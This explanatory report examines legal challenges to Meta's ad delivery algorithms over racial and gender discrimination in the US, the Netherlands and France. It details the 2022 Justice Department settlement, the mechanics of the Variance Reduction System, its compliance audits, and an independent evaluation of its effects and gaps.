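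A suit by the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, D.C., addresses delivery more directly. The group's *Complaint* (2025), filed under the District's human rights and consumer protection laws, alleges that Meta steers for-profit college ads disproportionately to Black users, much as the 2024 audit found. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* describes the suit as the first to challenge Meta over discrimination in education ads.

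On 24 July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court refused Meta's request to dismiss the suit. In her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, she reasoned that Section 230 protects a company only from claims over harm that originates in other people's content. The Equal Rights Center objected to Meta directing the colleges' ads to people by race, not to what the ads said. The colleges had to supply ads for Meta to steer, but the judge held that this was not enough to give Meta immunity.

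She also found that the group had adequately alleged a disparate impact, because it had connected a specific practice, the use of the delivery algorithm, to a racial disparity. The ruling supports the argument Ali and colleagues made about Section 230, but it is an early ruling by a trial court. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the order does not establish that Meta discriminated. The judge noted that neither the Supreme Court nor the District's highest court had decided how far Section 230 immunity extends in such cases.

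### Decisions in Europe

Researchers and campaigners have found similar patterns outside the United States. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* described an experiment with job ads on Facebook and Google in which the platforms' optimisation relied on gender stereotypes. The campaign group Global Witness later ran job ads on Facebook in six countries, including France and the Netherlands, and found that ads for mechanic jobs went mostly to men and ads for preschool teaching jobs mostly to women.

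On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided a complaint based on that work. It found that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which manages Facebook ads in Europe, had engaged in indirect sex discrimination, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Indirect discrimination, which is similar to disparate impact, occurs when a practice that looks neutral disadvantages one group without sufficient justification.

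During the case, Meta Ireland acknowledged that a user's gender can be part of the algorithm, Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. Outside experiments could not have produced this evidence. The company did not refute the claim that using gender can promote stereotyping. The Institute held that Meta had failed to show that its system did not discriminate, and that the company should have monitored and adjusted it. The Institute's decision is not legally binding, but experts told Dotto that a Dutch court would have to consider the findings if the dispute went further.

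On 10 October 2025, France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, found that Facebook's system for job ads treats users differently because of their gender, and called this indirect discrimination. It recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France take steps to make job ads non-discriminatory. Meta rejected the ruling, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*.

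## What did the US government make Meta change, and did it work?

The US government got Meta to change how it delivers housing ads by settling the case that resulted from HUD's 2019 charge. The later Dutch and French decisions did not force Meta to change how it delivers ads.

### The government's case

Soon after the charge, Facebook chose to move the dispute from HUD's own judges to a federal court. The government would normally have had 30 days to sue, but the two sides extended the deadline while they negotiated. The Justice Department filed its complaint on 21 June 2022, along with a settlement. According to ProPublica, this was the first time the federal government had challenged algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act.

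In its *Complaint* (2022), the Justice Department objected to Meta's targeting tools, its tool for finding users who resemble an advertiser's customers, and its ad delivery. In 2019, HUD had offered little evidence about delivery, but the government had since run its own tests. In one set, it advertised real, randomly selected homes in two adjacent towns in New York State. One town was more than 60% African-American and the other more than 90% white. The target audience lived near the towns but not in them, and included equal numbers of Black and white people with similar incomes, ages and gender mix. Facebook showed the ads over 80,000 times. It disproportionately showed white users the ads for the mostly white town and Black users the ads for the mostly Black town.

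Ali and colleagues did not match their audiences by income, so differences in wealth could have explained some of the racial skew in their housing ads. The government's test makes that explanation less likely. But the department did not publish the size of the steering, which it called "substantial and highly statistically significant."

The department also made allegations that no outside experiment could have supported. It said Facebook had acknowledged in 2018 that its prediction algorithms included race and sex as variables. It also alleged that those algorithms had learned from data collected while housing advertisers could still exclude people by race or gender. People who never saw a housing ad couldn't click on one, so the system would later underestimate their interest. This may be one source of the associations that Ali and colleagues detected, though the department did not measure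 its effect.

The complaint doesn't name the 2019 study, but it cites an unnamed academic paper from December 2019 about the tool for finding similar users. That paper is probably a different study, whose team included Sapiezynski, Rieke and Mislove, who also worked on the 2019 study. The complaint also mentions unnamed researchers who found that Facebook was less likely to show white users a housing ad picturing a Black family than the same ad with a white family. This also seems to be a different study, because the housing ads in the 2019 study varied the price and type of home. The government pursued the same theory as Ali and colleagues, but the complaint doesn't establish that their study influenced the case.

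Meta denied wrongdoing, and because it settled, no court ruled on any of these allegations.

### What Meta agreed to

The court approved the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) on 27 June 2022. Meta agreed to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. Its advertising revenue in 2021 was about $115 billion, so it took in the amount of the penalty roughly every 32 seconds. The settlement also required Meta to change its systems, which mattered far more than the penalty.

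One change was that Meta had to stop offering *Special Ad Audiences* for housing ads. This tool had replaced Lookalike Audiences for housing, job and credit ads after the March 2019 settlement. It still found users who resembled the people on an advertiser's list, but without considering gender, age and similar characteristics. Leaving these out barely changed the results in the test the government cited. When the list was all male, the ad's audience was 99% male with the old tool and more than 95% male with the new one. The remaining data about users evidently still revealed a lot about their gender.

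The settlement also required Meta to build a system that would make the people who saw each housing ad more closely match the group eligible to see it. The two sides had until December 2022 to agree on how well the system had to work. If they didn't, the settlement would lapse and the government could go back to court. They agreed, and Meta launched the *Variance Reduction System* (VRS) for US housing ads in January 2023.

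Meta voluntarily extended the system to US job and credit ads later that year. Roy Austin, then Meta's vice president of civil rights, announced the extension in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). When Meta first described the plan in 2022, it said the system would also match audiences by age, but the settlement covers only sex and estimated race or ethnicity.

### How the VRS works

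The system starts from a baseline called the *eligible ratio*, which is each group's share of all the ads, from any advertiser, that the eligible users saw in the previous 30 days. Suppose an advertiser targets 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and in those 30 days the men saw 40,000 ads and the women 60,000. The eligible ratio is 40% men and 60% women, even though the audience is split evenly, because people who use the platform more count for more. Meta estimates the ratio from a sample of the eligible users.

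Once the ad is running, the system calculates the *delivery ratio*, each group's share of that ad's impressions. It then compares the two:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If 70% of the impressions go to men and 30% to women, the variance is ½ × (|0.4 − 0.7| + |0.6 − 0.3|) = 0.30, or 30%. This is the share of impressions that would have to move from men to women to match the baseline. The formula halves the sum because it counts each moved impression twice, as a loss for one group and a gain for another.

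Meta calculates variance separately for gender and race. It takes gender from users' profiles. It estimates race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's surname and zip code to calculate the probability that they belong to each of four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other. If the most likely group has a probability of at least 50%, Meta counts the person in that group. Meta also adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can trace them back to an individual.

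To change who sees the ad, the system multiplies the advertiser's bid. In the invented auction from earlier, the job ad scored 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 for the woman and lost to a rival ad that scored 0.07. If the VRS finds that too few women are seeing the ad, it could apply a multiplier of 1.5:

5 × 1.5 × 0.01 = 0.075

The job ad now wins, and the woman sees it. The system can also lower bids for people in a group that is seeing too much of the ad. The man's score was 0.10, so a multiplier of 0.6 would cut it to 0.06, and he would see the rival ad instead. Meta has not published the multipliers it uses.

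A machine-learning model raises or lowers the bid, depending on which it predicts will reduce the variance. Its inputs are a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance measurements. Meta does not give it the user's gender or race, but the summary presumably correlates with them, since otherwise the model couldn't shift the audience in the right direction. The system keeps measuring and adjusting for as long as the ad runs.

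The VRS therefore adjusts the outcome of the auction without changing the original predictions. Facebook can still estimate that a woman is half as likely as a man to click on an ad, and the multiplier then offsets some of that estimate's effect on the auction.

### The targets and the reviewer

The Justice Department announced the agreed targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, Meta had to keep variance to 10% or less by gender for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, and by race for 81.0% of them. The gender target started at 82.6% in April, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a legal blog. Slightly lower targets applied to all housing ads with at least 300 impressions, and ads with fewer impressions did not count.

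The consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's results every four months. Meta proposed the firm and paid its fees, with the Justice Department's consent. The table combines figures for the larger ads from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), published in June, and its October report.

| Limit on variance | Target share of ads | January–April 2024 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
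| Gender, at most 10% | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Gender, at most 5% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, at most 10% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Race, at most 5% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods. For each ad, it gave Guidehouse the total impressions by group, and Guidehouse recalculated the variance from those totals. The two sets of results matched exactly, which shows that Meta calculated the variance correctly but not that the totals were right. Guidehouse did not have the underlying records for individual users, so it tested Meta's methods on artificial data it had created. It ran no test ads and received no information about what the ads cost.

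The checks found that Meta had left some housing ads out of its calculations because advertisers had also labelled them as job or credit ads. They also found that a software fault had made some of the samples of eligible users too small during the first half of January 2024. Guidehouse estimated the effect of each problem and concluded that Meta would still have met its targets. The settlement entitled Guidehouse to ask for any further information it needed, and the court could resolve disputes over access, so Guidehouse could in principle have done more than recheck totals.

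### An independent test

Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the VRS from outside Meta in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). The team included Korolova, a co-author of the 2019 study. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which should turn the VRS on, and once without the label. Real housing ads must carry the label, so the researchers advertised other things: a hair product stereotypically associated with Black women, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. They repeated the comparison on three audiences for gender and three for race, which made 36 pairs.

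The VRS reduced the variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 cases, and to below 5% in 15 of them. The gender results are much less informative, because the variance was already below 5% without the VRS in 15 of 18 cases.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratio, so they estimated it from the average audience of their own VRS ads, which was 42% Black and 58% white. This is partly circular, because if the VRS had steered every ad towards the same wrong mix, the ads would still have matched the baseline. But the researchers also estimated how many people on their lists Meta had matched to accounts, and that group was 43% Black and 57% white. The two estimates are close, so the baseline is unlikely to be badly wrong.

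The method also assumes that the paired ads faced the same competition and that the housing label changes nothing else about delivery. The competition may have differed, because the ads ran on separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other. A failure of either assumption seems unlikely to explain such a consistent racial result, but it could affect smaller differences.

### Fewer people saw the ads

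In the same experiments, reach fell by an average of 9.82% with the VRS on, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.02%. These are largely the same effect, since an ad with a fixed budget costs more per person when it reaches fewer people.

Imana and colleagues looked at each group separately for the hair product ad and found that, in four of the six comparisons, the ad reached fewer people in both groups when the VRS was on. This is called *levelling down*, meaning the audience becomes more balanced but neither group gains access. They later corrected an error in their figures for men, but their conclusions did not change.

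The VRS costs advertisers money, and some people miss ads because of it. Meta doesn't tell advertisers how the VRS has changed their bids, so they can't see how much they are paying for it.

### Job and credit ads

The settlement required the VRS only for housing ads. To test whether it worked as well for job and credit ads, the researchers ran the hair product ad again with those labels. The audience was 43–44% Black when the ad was labelled as housing and 55–60% Black when it was labelled as employment or credit, which was closer to the 60–65% with no label.

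This suggests that Meta's voluntary version is much weaker, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one ad, which was not for a job or a loan, tested on three audiences. The result is still worrying because many of the largest skews in the 2019 study were in job ads. Meta has published no targets for job or credit ads, so outsiders have no standard to hold it to.

### Gaps in the settlement

Some of the weaknesses come from the settlement's terms. Variance is calculated from impressions, so a person who sees an ad many times is counted many times. Imana and colleagues describe an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, the ad's variance by gender is zero, although 100 times as many men as women have seen it. They recommend measuring reach instead, which is the number of different people who see the ad.

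The targets also give every ad equal weight, regardless of size. Up to 19% of the larger housing ads can exceed 10% variance by race, and those could be the biggest campaigns. To see how much this might matter, the researchers examined nearly 33,000 American political ads with at least 300 impressions each. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all the impressions. Housing ads may have a different range of sizes, and there is no evidence that Meta has favoured small campaigns in this way. The Justice Department said the VRS would run on all housing ads, but Meta could meet the targets even if it worked poorly on the largest ones.

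Ebadolahi (2025) of Upturn adds in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer based on the evaluation, that the VRS doesn't account for other protected characteristics, such as disability, or for combinations of race and gender. For example, an ad shown only to Black men and white women could look balanced by both race and gender even though no Black women saw it.

Imana and colleagues argue that levelling down is avoidable. They compared the VRS with simply splitting a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split budget reached more people in each group than the VRS did for the same money.

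The comparison somewhat favors the alternative, because the researchers knew people's race from voter records, whereas Meta has to estimate it. Ordinary housing advertisers couldn't use the method themselves, because Meta no longer lets them target by race or gender. The researchers suggest that Meta could split budgets for advertisers, using the same estimates it uses for the VRS. They have not tested how well that would work, but their results are good evidence that Meta could look for a cheaper design.

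Meta published its case for the VRS before this evaluation. Austin pointed to Guidehouse's findings that the system met its targets, and wrote that approaches to algorithmic fairness were still evolving. The evaluation suggests that those targets measured too little, though it doesn't contradict Guidehouse's findings on housing ads.

### After June 2026

The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless Meta and the government agreed to extend it, the court's oversight ended that day, along with Meta's obligation to run the VRS and report on it. The available sources don't show whether they extended it. The Justice Department's web page on the case does not mention an extension, but it was last updated in January 2025.

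It is also unclear whether Meta still runs the VRS. On 29 July, Meta still had separate rules for housing, employment and financial ads, according to its technical notes for advertisers, *Introducing Graph API v26 and Marketing API v26* (2026). Those categories trigger both the VRS and the targeting limits that date from 2019, so Meta still using them doesn't show that the VRS is still running.

The federal government has retreated from disparate-impact enforcement since 2025, but it is unknown whether this affected the settlement. The government released only the claims it had as of June 2022, and its promise not to bring another housing case over the same practices lasts only as long as the settlement. If the settlement has expired, the government could sue Meta over its conduct since then. A disparate-impact case now seems unlikely, but the 2022 complaint also alleged intentional discrimination,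 which does not depend on that theory.
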